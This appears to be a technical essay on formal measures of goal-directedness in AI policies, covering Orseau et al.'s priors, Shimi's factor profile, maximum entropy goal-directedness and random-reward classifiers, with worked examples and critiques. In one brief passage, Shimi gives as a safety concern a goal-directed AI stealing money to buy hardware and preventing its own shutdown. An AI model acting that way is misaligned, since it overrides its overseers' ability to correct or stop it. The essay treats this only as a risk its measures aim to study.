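The speed prior creates the opposite problem. It penalises devices for computation but does not penalise agents for planning. The triviality construction can also turn a device into an agent whose utility function rewards doing whatever the device does, so under this prior everything might look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues propose penalising goals more heavily, for example with a weight of 2^(−2ℓ(u)) instead of 2^(−ℓ(u)). A fast device of 1,000 bits would then outweigh the agent that imitates it, because the agent's utility function would need about 1,000 bits and would be penalised as if it had 2,000.

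With this correction, an agent beats the device that imitates it only if 2ℓ(u) is less than ℓ(u) + c + log₂ t, where t is the device's running time. Subtracting ℓ(u) from both sides leaves

ℓ(u) < c + log₂ t.

So the goal has to be short compared with the work of pursuing it. Winning at Go fits this condition well, because the rules are short and finding good moves is hard. But the factor of 2 is only an example, and a different factor would change the threshold. The grid-world experiments used neither prior, so they do not show how well the correction works.

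### Whether the two descriptions compete

A later result makes the method in *Agents and Devices* harder to interpret. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that for every deterministic policy there is some combination of a goal and an environment for which that policy alone is optimal. The environment only has to be one that the policy could be said to believe in, not the real one. For instance, any such policy is uniquely optimal in a world where any deviation from it makes success permanently impossible.

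This result extends the triviality result from desires to beliefs. McGregor and colleagues call it "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge for the Bayesian approach, because agents have no distinctive kind of behaviour by which a test could recognise them. They also argue that a mechanism and a goal are two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour, not competing hypotheses. For example, a robot's movement can be explained both by its gears turning and by its goal of reaching an apple.

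That is a good reason not to read "0.87 for an agent" as the chance that some hidden fact is true. Orseau and colleagues largely agree, since they call the probability subjective and accept that every system can be described either way. The number still shows which family of descriptions predicts the behaviour better, and by how much. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot make this comparison, as it cannot rank a natural attribution above one in which the policy believes that any deviation means failure.

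*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) takes a decision problem in which the actor sees only part of the state, and checks whether the system's internal states could represent beliefs about the hidden part under which its actions are optimal for the goal. This can be done without comparing predictions, but it requires knowing how the internal states change, which behaviour alone does not reveal.

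Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because any score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. One of their examples is a stone that supposedly craves cheese but cannot move, so its behaviour is the same whether it is optimal or random. Comparing the hypothesis that the stone is an agent with the hypothesis that it is a device should leave the odds at 1 to 1, because both predict the only thing it can do.

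The example of the path that changes course supports Rajcic and Søgaard, because one change to the model of agents reversed the result. But two observers who agree on the rules, goals and weights will calculate the same odds from the same behaviour. The choice of model has to be justified, and Shah's relatives could not justify theirs.

### Shimi's explainability factor

Shimi also compares goals with mechanisms, but uses two separate scores where Orseau and colleagues use one probability. The explainability factor measures how well a goal g accounts for what π does. It relies on a second policy, μ, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for reaching g. This policy need not be optimal, because a decent but imperfect attempt at the goal may explain π just as well. It only has to earn a certain multiple of the reward that random actions earn. Shimi has no principled way to choose that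 multiple, but without this requirement μ could be a policy with no tendency towards g.

Let q(s, a) be the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and then following μ. At each step, Shimi's formula subtracts the value of the action π chose from the value of the best action, then divides by the value of the best action. It averages this over the steps of each run, then over starting states and environments, and takes the highest result over all μ.

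As written, the formula measures error, although Shimi treats a high score as a good explanation. If the values are positive, the score is 0 when π always takes the action that μ rates highest, and it rises when π chooses worse actions, so taking the highest score selects the μ that fits worst. The score should also lie between 0 and 1, but Shimi's reward of −1 for each step outside the target states makes the values negative, so the score is zero or below.

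Both problems disappear if the reward is positive on arrival and shrinks with each step of delay, and if the formula measures agreement:

expl(g) = highest over μ of the average of [q(s, π's action) ÷ highest q(s, a)].

A policy that always takes the best-rated action now scores 1.

The score for mechanical models already runs in the right direction, although Shimi's notation labels it an error. It considers every simple program d whose description is shorter than some limit C, and finds the one that most often chooses the same action as π:

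mech(π) = highest over d with K(d) < C of the average share of steps on which d and π agree.

Shimi then subtracts mech(π) from expl(g). A result near 1 means that the goal explains the policy much better than the simple mechanism does, a result near −1 means the reverse, and a result near 0 means that both explain it about equally well or equally badly.

Even after the repair, the two scores are on different scales. Suppose the target is at the far right of a long corridor, and each step of delay reduces the reward by 10%. A step to the left delays arrival by two steps, one for the step itself and one to undo it, so it is worth 81% as much as a step to the right. A policy that moves left and right equally often, with no pattern, scores about 0.9 for the goal. No simple program will match much more than half of its moves, so the mechanical score is about 0.5. The difference of 0.4 suggests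 that the policy is pursuing the target, although it is pursuing nothing. This supports a commenter's objection that the explainability formula is arbitrary.

Counting agreements on both sides would fix this example, since each score would then be about 0.5. Shimi notes that simple counting has a drawback when some actions resemble each other. If a policy steers in increments of 5 degrees, a count treats a prediction that is off by one increment as no better than one that points the opposite way, though it is much better. He suggests adjusting the mechanical score to reflect how similar the actions are.

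The limit C is harder to set. Shimi assumes that C is much smaller than K(π), so that the mechanical model simplifies the policy rather than copying it. This works for a large neural network, but the thermostat's rule is already about as short as a rule can be, so no program below the limit predicts it well. The thermostat would then get a low mechanical score even though its mechanism can be stated in one line. Using the same limit for every policy would avoid this, because the thermostat's rule could then count as its own explanation.

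## Measuring how well a goal predicts imperfect choices

Shimi's explainability factor does not specify how imperfectly its model policy may pursue the goal, and Orseau and colleagues assumed that a disastrous mistake is as likely as a trivial one. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) follow Dennett in measuring how well one can predict a policy's behaviour by assuming that it pursues some utility function. They consider every level of success at the goal, and at each level they use the policy that is otherwise as random as possible. They call the resulting score maximum entropy goal-directedness.

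### Entropy, cross-entropy and the rationality parameter

The entropy of a choice measures how unpredictable it is. If a policy takes action a with probability p(a), the entropy is

H(p) = −sum over a of p(a) × log p(a).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An even choice between two actions has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats, and a certain choice has an entropy of 0. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model q predicts choices that actually follow p:

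H(p, q) = −sum over a of p(a) × log q(a).

The expected log loss is lowest when q equals p. Log loss penalises overconfidence heavily, since a model that gives an action a probability of 1% loses 4.6 nats every time the action occurs.

To score a policy π for a utility function U, take every level of expected utility that some policy can attain. At each level, keep only the policy with the highest entropy. Then find which of these policies predicts π best, meaning with the lowest cross-entropy. The score is the improvement over guessing uniformly, added up over all the decisions:

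score = cross-entropy of uniform guessing − cross-entropy of the best model.

The model must have maximum entropy so that it uses only information that U supplies. Otherwise, any policy with the right expected utility could serve as the model, including π itself, and every goal would seem to predict π as well as possible.

For a single decision, the policies that remain all have the same form. They choose each action with a probability proportional to

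exp(β × expected utility of the action),

where β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random. As β increases, better actions become more likely, and at infinity only the best remain, with equal probabilities if there are several. A negative β favours worse actions.

### The mouse and the cheese

In the paper's example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which gives an expected utility of 0.6. The model that predicts it best also chooses the cheese with probability 0.8, so

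e^β ÷ (e^β + e^(−β)) = 0.8.

This gives e^(2β) = 4, so β is log 2. The model's cross-entropy is 0.50 nats, compared with 0.69 for uniform guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, because the model with infinite β predicts it perfectly. A mouse that always goes right scores 0, since it gets the cheese only half the time.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. A score of 0.19 corresponds to odds of only about 1.2 to 1 from a typical move, but a hundred such moves would typically give odds of over 200 million to 1. The maximum score therefore rises with the length of the task, by 0.69 for each choice between two actions and 1.39 for each choice between four, so scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable.

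A mouse that avoids the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19, with β = −log 2. The equal scores make sense if the aim is to tell whether the mouse's results are accidental, because consistently missing the cheese is as unlikely to happen by chance as consistently finding it. To distinguish the two, one can give a negative score to any policy that does worse than random, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest.

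The score also stays the same if all the utilities are multiplied by a nonzero number or have a constant added to them. This matters because a utility function's scale is usually arbitrary. With β fixed at 1, the model would beat uniform guessing by 0.17 nats on the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time. Doubling the utilities would make the model overconfident and leave it 0.12 nats worse than uniform guessing on the same mouse. When β can vary, halving it cancels the doubling.

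### Goals out of reach

If a policy's decisions cannot affect the utility, every policy attains the same expected utility, so the only model left is the uniformly random one and the score is 0. On this measure, therefore, no policy can be goal-directed towards something it cannot influence.

Rajcic and Søgaard test this with a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. The mouse scores 0. They point out that no mouse could score higher there, so the score doesn't show that this one has no desire for cheese. That is correct, but a measure of evidence should give 0 here, because nothing the mouse does in that maze could reveal the desire. In another of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They argue that the score depends on what counts as affecting the utility. But under the definition, the score seems clearly to be 0 if every route leads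 to the same utility.

Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The measure can compare some of these goals, but it is inherently biased towards the nearer ones.

### Means score at least as high as ends

Suppose a policy's choices lead to an intermediate outcome S, which leads to a final outcome T, and that once S is fixed, the probability of each final outcome is the same for every policy. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the policy then scores at least as high for S as for T, if each score uses the best-fitting utility function over that outcome. They call S a pseudo-terminal goal, because the policy seems to pursue it for its own sake.

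The proof takes any utility function over T and defines one over S by giving each value of S the average utility that follows from it. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both functions, so any model that predicts the policy from a utility function over T can also be obtained from one over S.

If the mouse's moves affect its hunger only through what it eats, then "eat cheese" scores at least as high as "stop being hungry". The two scores are equal if the mouse cares only about hunger. If it takes cheddar but refuses equally filling brie, the type of food predicts its choices better than hunger does. Behaviour can therefore never favour hunger over food as the goal. However, an observer doesn't need to wait for distant consequences. If today's choices affect next week only through tomorrow, a policy that pursues something next week will also seem to pursue some state of affairs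 tomorrow.

The theorem doesn't cover every means to an end. A mouse that always finds the cheese gets it by moving to the correct side, but it scores 0 for its own position because it goes left as often as right. The theorem's condition fails here because the chance that a mouse on the left has cheese depends on its policy. An observer can see the pattern only by considering the positions of the mouse and the cheese together. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about systems that follow instructions. A robot that takes each parcel to whichever room someone requests will seem to have no preferred destination unless the outcome being scored includes the request.

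### When the utility function is unknown

An observer might suspect that a video recommender is influencing its users' preferences but not know in which direction. The observer can then score the policy against a class of utility functions and take the highest score. If the only outcomes are cheese and no cheese, there are just three cases to try (preferring cheese, preferring no cheese and being indifferent), because the scale of the utility function doesn't matter.

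For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust the network and β together. They raise β when the observed policy achieves more utility than the model and lower it when the policy achieves less, so the two achieve the same utility at the best β. The search for β always finds the best value for a given utility function, but the search for a utility function may stop at one that is only better than similar ones, so it gives only a lower limit on the true score. Both searches require trying out policies in the environment, so recordings of behaviour are not enough.

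### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The policy starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner while avoiding a cliff along the top row. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing it one square further up than its move would have taken it. The reward is 10 on the target square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 elsewhere.

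In one experiment, the policies took the best action except on a fraction of steps, when they acted at random. As that fraction rose from 10% to 50% and then 90%, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20 and then 0.008. The score for the best-fitting utility function also fell, from 26.1 to 2.9 and then 0.09, so the nearly random policy did not seem to be pursuing any goal.

The other experiment used policies that were optimal for targets of different sizes, from one square to four.

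| Length of target | Score for the true reward | Score for the best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Wider targets are easier to reach, so reaching one is weaker evidence that a policy was aiming for it. The score for the true reward therefore fell as the target widened, apart from a small rise at the end. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the policies headed for the nearest target squares, and a goal limited to those squares predicted their moves better than the true reward did. An observer who chose the highest-scoring goal would therefore choose a narrower goal than the one for which the policy is optimal. In the first row, the goal found by the search scored slightly lower than the true reward, so the search had not found the best one.

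The two experiments also differ in a way the paper does not discuss. An optimal policy scored 37.8 for a one-square target, but one that acted at random on 10% of its steps scored only 2.4. This is probably because a single β makes serious mistakes much rarer than minor ones, while random actions are equally common beside the cliff and far from it. Fitting occasional serious mistakes requires a lower β, and the model then predicts almost random behaviour wherever mistakes would be minor.

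For example, suppose a policy faces two equally common kinds of two-option choice. Picking the worse option loses 1 unit of utility in one kind and 20 in the other, and the policy does so 10% of the time in both. The best β is about 0.12, at which the model predicts that the policy will get 47% of the lower-stakes choices wrong. The average score is 0.21 per choice, whereas it would be 0.37 if every mistake lost the same amount of utility. A policy that usually chooses well can therefore score low because its mistakes don't fit the model. Searching for a best-fitting goal can partly avoid this problem by finding a utility function under which those mistakes lose little utility, which may be why the score for the best-fitting goal fell much less.

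### Dependence on what the observer measures

With a flexible enough class of utility functions, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for its own actions. There is therefore little point in scoring a language model for the text it outputs, which is its action. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this triviality result by letting the observer leave actions out of the outcomes being scored. But if the observer leaves out the outcome the policy pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. Recording only whether the mouse got cheese, and not which kind, can also change the result. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that a low score shows a lack of evidence, not necessarily a lack of goal-directedness.

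*The Veto Variable* (2026) regards this dependence as an advantage. In response to the worry that ascribing a goal is only interpretation, it points out that such a measure makes the interpretation explicit, because every score is relative to stated candidate goals. This is a fair reply to Rajcic and Søgaard, who deny that the scores are objective, but it doesn't tell the observer which candidates to include.

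The score also depends on which situations arise. Suppose the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse that always goes right now gets the cheese 90% of the time and scores 0.37, nearly twice the score of the mouse that looks for the cheese and finds it 80% of the time. The mouse that ignores the cheese therefore appears to pursue it more strongly. The same problem makes goal misgeneralisation hard to detect from training behaviour.

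In longer tasks, a policy's choices affect which situations it meets, so two policies that differ only in the first state can spend their time in different places and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating the score after changing the environment, which might distinguish true goals from those that fit the policy's behaviour only under the usual conditions. An earlier causal definition of an agent also relied on such changes. Under that definition, a system is an agent if it would act differently if its actions had different effects. This test gives only a yes or no answer and requires someone to label in advance which variables describe the environment's mechanisms.

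### Weak senses and weak planning

Everitt and colleagues later criticised the maximum entropy score, which Everitt had also worked on, and other earlier measures for failing to separate goal-directedness from ability. How far this criticism applies depends on what the observer records. Suppose a mouse always follows its nose, but its nose is right only 80% of the time. If the observer records only where the cheese is, the mouse scores 0.19. If the observer records what the mouse smells, it scores the full 0.69, because following the smell is the only optimal policy for an animal with that nose. The score can therefore allow for poor senses, but it has no similar way to allow for poor planning.

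The maximum entropy score needs the probability of each action, which is hard to measure for language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compared a model's moves with optimal ones instead of using this score, but it met the same difficulty. Once the model has written out its reasoning, it assigns its next move a probability close to 1, which hides how much its choices vary between runs. The researchers therefore ran the model ten times on each grid and counted its moves.

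### Drawing policies from random rewards

Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, proposed a measure that doesn't require the observer to name a goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, developed it further. It compares two ways of producing a policy. One draws a reward function at random and takes a policy that is optimal for it, while the other simply draws a policy at random. The measure is the ratio

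G(π) = probability of π by drawing a reward ÷ probability of π by drawing a policy.

In a world with two rooms, for example, a policy either stays or moves to the other room at each step. Two options in each room make four possible policies. If each room has a random reward, the best policy is to go to the room with the higher reward and stay there. "End up in the first room" and "end up in the second room" are therefore each optimal half the time. Drawing policies at random produces each of them a quarter of the time, so the ratio of the two frequencies is 2. The policies "always stay" and "always move" have a ratio of 0 because they are never optimal.

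The measure is another response to the triviality result because it considers how many reward functions favour a policy rather than whether one exists. Both "always stay" and "always move" are optimal for some reward on actions, but neither is optimal for any unequal pair of room rewards.

The ratio is hard to calculate directly in larger environments, so Xu and Rivera estimate it with a classifier. They produce equal numbers of policies with each method and train the classifier to tell which method produced each policy. If the classifier assigns probability p to the reward-based method, Bayes' rule gives G = p ÷ (1 − p). In the two-room world, a perfect classifier would give "end up in the first room" a probability of 2/3, matching the ratio of 2.

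Xu and Rivera also sample sparse reward functions, which reward only some states or moves and give almost nothing for the rest. These functions are simpler to specify, and Xu and Rivera expect that the optimal policies for them will look further ahead.

### Small worlds, taxis and language models

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 environments with ten states and four actions, in which the policy could always choose to stay where it was, and trained classifiers to distinguish optimal policies from random ones. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed put, followed by how many other states it could reach directly from the ones it visited. Optimal policies stayed put less often and could reach more states. This is expected, since a reward-seeking policy benefits from stopping in a high-reward state but not in every state. The classifiers could not reliably distinguish policies for sparse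 rewards from policies for ordinary ones. The earlier post suggests that these small environments may be too simple to show the difference.

In environments where actions had less orderly effects, the researchers sampled 10,000 random reward functions and found almost no repeated optimal policies. They concluded that optimal policies were spread roughly evenly over all possible policies, which would put every ratio near 1. But ten states and four actions allow about a million policies, so 10,000 draws would produce few repeats unless some policies were strongly favoured.

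A harder test used a game in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, a sequel to the post, reported that the classifiers' ratings matched intuition, including for policies altered to get stuck in loops. But the classifiers had learned from policies trained for 1,000 games, and their ratings began to fall for policies trained for more than 10,000. In Xu and Rivera's later tests with somewhat different reward functions, the altered policies got about the same ratings as the originals. Xu and Rivera call the taxi results inconclusive. The classifiers may have been detecting how often a policy stays put, which is only a clue to whether it seeks reward.

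They also tested the idea on Llama 2, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on every word fragment of solutions to maths problems, some on ten random fragments per solution, and some on only one. A classifier given the models' internal activity could rank the three kinds correctly, even on a second set of problems. But training on fewer fragments is only loosely similar to having a sparse goal, so the result mainly shows that this kind of training can be detected from a model's internal activity.

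Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical of such classifiers. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the networks' weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. Their test used the networks' weights, not their activity, so it doesn't contradict the Llama result.

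Even a perfect classifier would not identify which goal a policy pursues. In the two-room world, "end up in the first room" and "end up in the second room" have the same ratio, so the ratio can't distinguish them. The ratio can also be low for a policy that single-mindedly pursues an unusual goal, if few of the randomly drawn reward functions would make that policy optimal.

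## Combining the criteria into a profile for each goal

Shimi proposed his factors for complexity, generalisation, efficiency and explainability together in March 2021. A policy's complete behaviour is a list of actions too long for anyone to read, and Shimi wanted to reduce it to a few numbers that people can reason about. He allowed the observer to calculate anything from that list, however long it took, and left for later the question of how to estimate the numbers for a real system.

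Every goal with a shorter description than the policy gets a profile of four numbers, one for each factor. The policy as a whole also gets a score, that of the best simple mechanical model, and the observer can compare this score with the explainability of any goal.

To find the goal that best represents the policy, Shimi looks mainly at generalisation. If one goal has a very large lead, about twice the generalisation of the runner-up, he would choose it. Otherwise, he would conclude that the policy has no clear representative goal. He uses complexity only to compare goals that are close on the other factors, as a clue to which one training is more likely to produce. He presents this rule as an intuition and does not derive it.

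One commenter asked what the numbers had to do with safety. Shimi replied that a system with one goal scoring far above the rest seemed more at risk of the problems associated with goal-directed AI, such as stealing money to buy hardware and prevent a shutdown. So the gap between the top goal and the others may matter, as well as which goal scores highest.

The proposal also extends to policies that act partly at random. The share of starting states from which the policy succeeds becomes a probability of success, and the number of steps becomes an expected number. For explainability, Shimi suggested comparing action probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse one set of probabilities predicts outcomes than the true set does. He noted that the divergence can be infinite. The goal-based model gets this worst possible score if it gives zero probability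 to an action that the policy takes, however rarely.

### An example with eight levels

Suppose a game has eight levels with one starting point each. A policy runs to the right-hand end of every level by the shortest route, which takes 10 steps. In four levels the coin is also at the right-hand end. In the other four it is 5 steps from the start but off the route, and the policy does not go to it. An observer considers three goals: the right-hand end, the coin, and either of the two. Suppose random actions take 50 steps to pass the chosen threshold for the first goal, 50 for the second and 25 for the third, so the trivialities are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04.

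| Goal | Levels in which the policy reaches it | Generalisation | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end | 8 of 8 | 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 | 1 |
| Coin | 4 of 8 | 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48 | 1 |
| Either | 8 of 8 | 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 | 0.75 |

The coin's efficiency is 1 because the factor leaves out the levels where the policy misses the coin. For "either", the ratio of optimal steps to actual steps is 1 in four levels and 5/10 in the other four, which averages 0.75.

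If the observer considered only the end and the coin, the end would barely qualify as the representative goal, because its generalisation, 0.98, is slightly more than twice the coin's, 0.48. But this depends on the mix of levels. If the coin were at the end in five of the eight levels, its generalisation would be 0.605 and the end would no longer qualify.

The third goal's 0.96 is almost as high as 0.98, so by Shimi's rule the policy has no representative goal in any case, even though it does the same thing in every level. Efficiency separates the two goals, because a policy pursuing either the end or the coin would have taken the nearby coin.

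Explainability may not help, because it scores a goal by whichever imperfect attempt at that goal best fits the policy. Always running to the right-hand end counts as an imperfect attempt at "either", since it always succeeds and does so much faster than random actions. This attempt also predicts every move the policy makes, so the wider goal can get a perfect score. Ruling this out would require a stricter standard for what counts as a decent attempt.

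### Goals that contain other goals

The same problem arises for almost any successful policy. A policy that reliably reaches the right-hand end also reliably achieves the goal "reach the right-hand end or the top left corner", which takes only a few more bits to describe. If both goals can be achieved from the same starting states, only the triviality correction can give the wider goal a lower generalisation factor.

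That correction is far too small for a rule that requires a factor of two. If the narrower goal scores 0.98, the wider one must score 0.49 or less, so its triviality must be at least 0.51. Triviality is 1 divided by a whole number of steps, so that number must be 1, which means random actions must achieve the wider goal at the first step. Taken literally, the rule will hardly ever find a representative goal.

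The example of bananas or chess comes from a comment on *Focus* by Joe Collman, another of the three reviewers. He suggested letting a goal specify different target states in each environment, as Shimi's later proposal does, and judging the system by the environment where it fits the goal worst. One of the environments would have no bananas, only the chess position with a winning move. Shimi liked the idea but replied that a wider goal would still always score at least as high as a narrower one, so wide goals needed a penalty.

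For the generalisation factor, Collman's suggestion works better than Shimi's reply implies. Suppose eight environments have bananas, two have only the chess position, and the policy looks for bananas in all ten. No starting state in the last two leads to bananas, so if the observer leaves those two out, the policy's share for "bananas" is 1. The policy could have achieved the wider goal, "bananas or chess", in those two by playing the winning move, but it didn't. Its share for that goal is therefore 0.8 on average and 0 in the worst environment. Shimi's rule uses the average, so the narrower goal would have at least twice the share only if at least half the environments had no bananas.

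In the same discussion, Shimi proposed weighting each goal in inverse proportion to its size, but this can favour the wrong goal. Suppose the right-hand end is a column of ten squares and the coin takes up one, so the end gets a weight of 0.1 and the coin a weight of 1. The policy reaches the end in all eight levels and the coin in four. Multiplying each weight by the share of levels in which the policy reaches that goal gives 0.1 for the end and 0.5 for the coin, even though the policy ignores the coin. The later correction, based on how long random actions take to reach a goal, avoids this mistake but is too weak to solve the problem.

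A goal can also be too narrow, which is part of Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how finely an observer should specify it. If the policy always finishes on the bottom square of the right-hand column, "the bottom right square" has the same efficiency as "the right-hand end" and slightly higher generalisation, because random actions take longer to reach it. MacDermott and colleagues' search favoured overly narrow goals in CliffWorld for a similar reason. More varied levels would help. For example, if a block covered the bottom square and the policy went to the square above it, the wider goal would fit better.

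Shimi left open whether there is a hierarchy among goals with similar generalisation. One fix would be to use efficiency to compare the leading goal with goals that contain it or lie within it, and to require the twofold lead only over the other goals. In the eight levels, the goal of reaching the end would then beat the coin goal on generalisation and the "either" goal on efficiency. But it still wouldn't have a clear lead over the goal of reaching the middle of the level unless the observer added levels that start beyond the middle.

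### Whether the profile is sufficient

Shimi called his numbers sufficient statistics, a term with an exact meaning. Suppose people's heights follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. After measuring a thousand people, someone could predict the next person's height as well from the mean and variance of those measurements as from the full list.

John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, objected that Shimi had not shown that the numbers were sufficient. To be sufficient, they would have to capture everything in the complete behaviour that could be relevant to goal-directedness. Shimi would therefore have to show that nothing relevant was left out, in addition to showing that each number was relevant. Wentworth found no attempt at such an argument.

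Far-sightedness may be the most obvious omission, since it is one of the five tests and no factor measures it. The collection of profiles may also contain too much. A policy with a 1,000-bit description could have almost 2^1000 admissible goals, each with its own four numbers. The full collection might preserve nearly everything relevant, but it would be no easier to read than the behaviour itself. If the observer keeps only a few leading goals, the collection becomes readable, but there is even less reason to think it sufficient.

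Wentworth's other objection was that the formulas are arbitrary. The explainability factor takes averages and maximums, and he asked why it didn't use a weighted average or a logarithm. Suppose the goal-based model values two actions at 10 and 8, and the policy takes the second. Shimi's original formula gives an error of (10 − 8) ÷ 10 = 0.2. Adding 90 to both values leaves the preferences unchanged but reduces the error to (100 − 98) ÷ 100 = 0.02, so the same goal seems to explain the same choice ten times better.

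That defect is easy to fix, but there are many ways to do it. Suppose a third action is worth 0. Dividing the shortfall by the gap between the best and worst actions gives 2/10, or 0.2, whatever constant one adds. Dividing it by the gap between the best action and the average of all three also removes the effect of the constant, but gives 2/4, or 0.5. The intuitive idea of a good explanation does not favour either formula. Wentworth argued that when conflicting formulas seem equally plausible, people do not yet understand the concept well enough to quantify it.

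He called the numbers proxies and compared them with judging an AI's actions by how often a human presses an approval button. A proxy may work well until someone optimises for it. Here, anyone under pressure to produce a particular explainability score could get it by adding a large constant to the action values, without changing the policy or its goal.

In a later essay, Wentworth illustrated the danger with engineers who try to keep messages secret by ensuring that the signal an enemy can see has zero correlation with the message. Suppose the message is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the signal is its square. The correlation is zero, but a signal of 0 reveals that the message is 0. Claude Shannon's mutual information would be above zero here, because it is zero only when the signal reveals nothing about the message. It measures how many bits the signal saves someone who needs to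 learn the message. Only one formula meets Shannon's requirement, whereas many formulas share the properties that make correlation seem a reasonable measure.

A reader of that essay doubted that only one measure could be right. Wentworth answered that an intuition might pick out a set of measures, but the formal definition should then match that set. This standard is demanding, and a formula doesn't always need to meet it. In the eight levels, the goal of reaching the end scores better than the goal of reaching the coin under any sensible formula, so choosing one arbitrarily does little harm. It does more harm when two goals have close scores or when developers use the score as a target.

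*Math That Clicks* sets the related standard that a reader should be able to recover the concept from the mathematics. Shimi's generalisation formula comes fairly close, since a reader can see that it is a success rate with a deduction for easy goals. His explainability formula does not, because a high score means a bad explanation.

### Shimi's concession and what followed

Shimi first replied that he had a vague sense, which he couldn't justify, that the properties were sufficient. He still thought the claim useful because people could test it. They could check whether the properties were enough to answer any given question about goals, and whether the formulas captured the properties. Wentworth agreed that the numbers might sometimes be enough to study a question, but said the formulas were definitely inadequate.

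After a private conversation, Shimi accepted the objection. He compared the arguments for a definition to a set of equations and the definition to a solution. If the equations have many solutions, presenting one as the only solution is misleading. He then set out to find arguments for generalisation, efficiency and explainability that would leave only one possible definition.

By August 2021 he was looking for those arguments in what the concept is used for. *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* gives his own March proposal as an example of rushing to a formula and then studying the formula instead of the idea. One remedy it offers, from Wentworth, is to define the concept for one application at a time and unify the definitions later. A commenter compared this to locating a point on a map from several bearings, and would not expect a good result from fewer than three applications.

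Shimi tried this in another post that month. One application of goal-directedness is the argument that most goals give a capable system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. He inferred that a system with low goal-directedness should not have these subgoals at all. A second application is to replace the assumption that AI systems are optimal, which they rarely are on real tasks. A definition must therefore include merely competent systems without including every policy. A third is to compare maximisers with AI systems designed to do what their overseers would approve of. Some researchers think the latter are less goal-directed, and Shimi agreed but could not explain why. These requirements rule out some definitions, but they do not determine, for instance, whether efficiency should be a ratio of steps.

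*Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, from the same month, describes his earlier ideas about behaviour as confused but keeps their aim. He argues that when people discuss goal-directedness, they care about a range of possible behaviours, and that a good definition would show which behaviours belong to it. He acknowledges that formalising this range may be impossible or impractical.

*Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* also suggests looking for cases where a definition gives a goal and its opposite nearly the same score. The March profile does well on this test when the goal is reaching the right-hand end. The opposite goal, "anywhere except the right-hand end", gets a generalisation of 0 because random actions satisfy it from the first step. But for the same reason, a policy that carefully steers around every coin scores 0 for "not touching the coin". The format covers only goals of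 reaching a state, so it can't properly represent goals of avoiding something or keeping it as it is. Shimi acknowledged that the format was limited.

### Vectors, rankings, sums and probabilities

Keeping the numbers separate, as a vector, avoids having to decide how much each is worth. One goal clearly beats another if it is at least as good on every factor and better on at least one. On generalisation and efficiency, the right-hand end beats both other goals in the eight levels by this test, which doesn't require a twofold lead.

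Suppose the policy instead goes straight to the coin, ending the level, in one of the four levels where the coin is off the route. The right-hand end now has a generalisation of 0.855 and an efficiency of 1, while "either" has a generalisation of 0.96 and an efficiency of 0.81. Each goal is ahead on one factor, so we can no longer tell from the vector alone which fits better.

Separate measures can still help explain a poor result. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports the entropy of the model's moves and their divergence from the optimal policy. Both rose on the harder grids. A model that had switched to another goal might also have diverged from the optimal policy, but it could have done so consistently, with low entropy. The rise in entropy looks more like difficulty with the task than a change of goal.

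Another option is to rank the factors and use each one only to break ties in those above it. If generalisation comes first, the right-hand end wins in the original eight levels by 0.98 to 0.96. But that margin comes entirely from the unreliable triviality correction. Treating small differences as ties creates a different problem. Suppose differences of less than 0.1 count as ties, and efficiency breaks them:

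| Goal | Generalisation | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.9 |

B beats A on efficiency, and C beats B on efficiency, but A beats C on generalisation. There is no best goal.

A weighted sum avoids such circles, but someone has to choose the weights. In the altered example, if the weight is split between generalisation and efficiency, "either" scores highest when generalisation has more than about 64% of it, and the right-hand end scores highest otherwise. In a sum, a high score on one factor can also make up for a score close to zero on another. With equal weights, a goal that the policy reaches in one level out of a thousand, by the shortest route, would score about 0.5.

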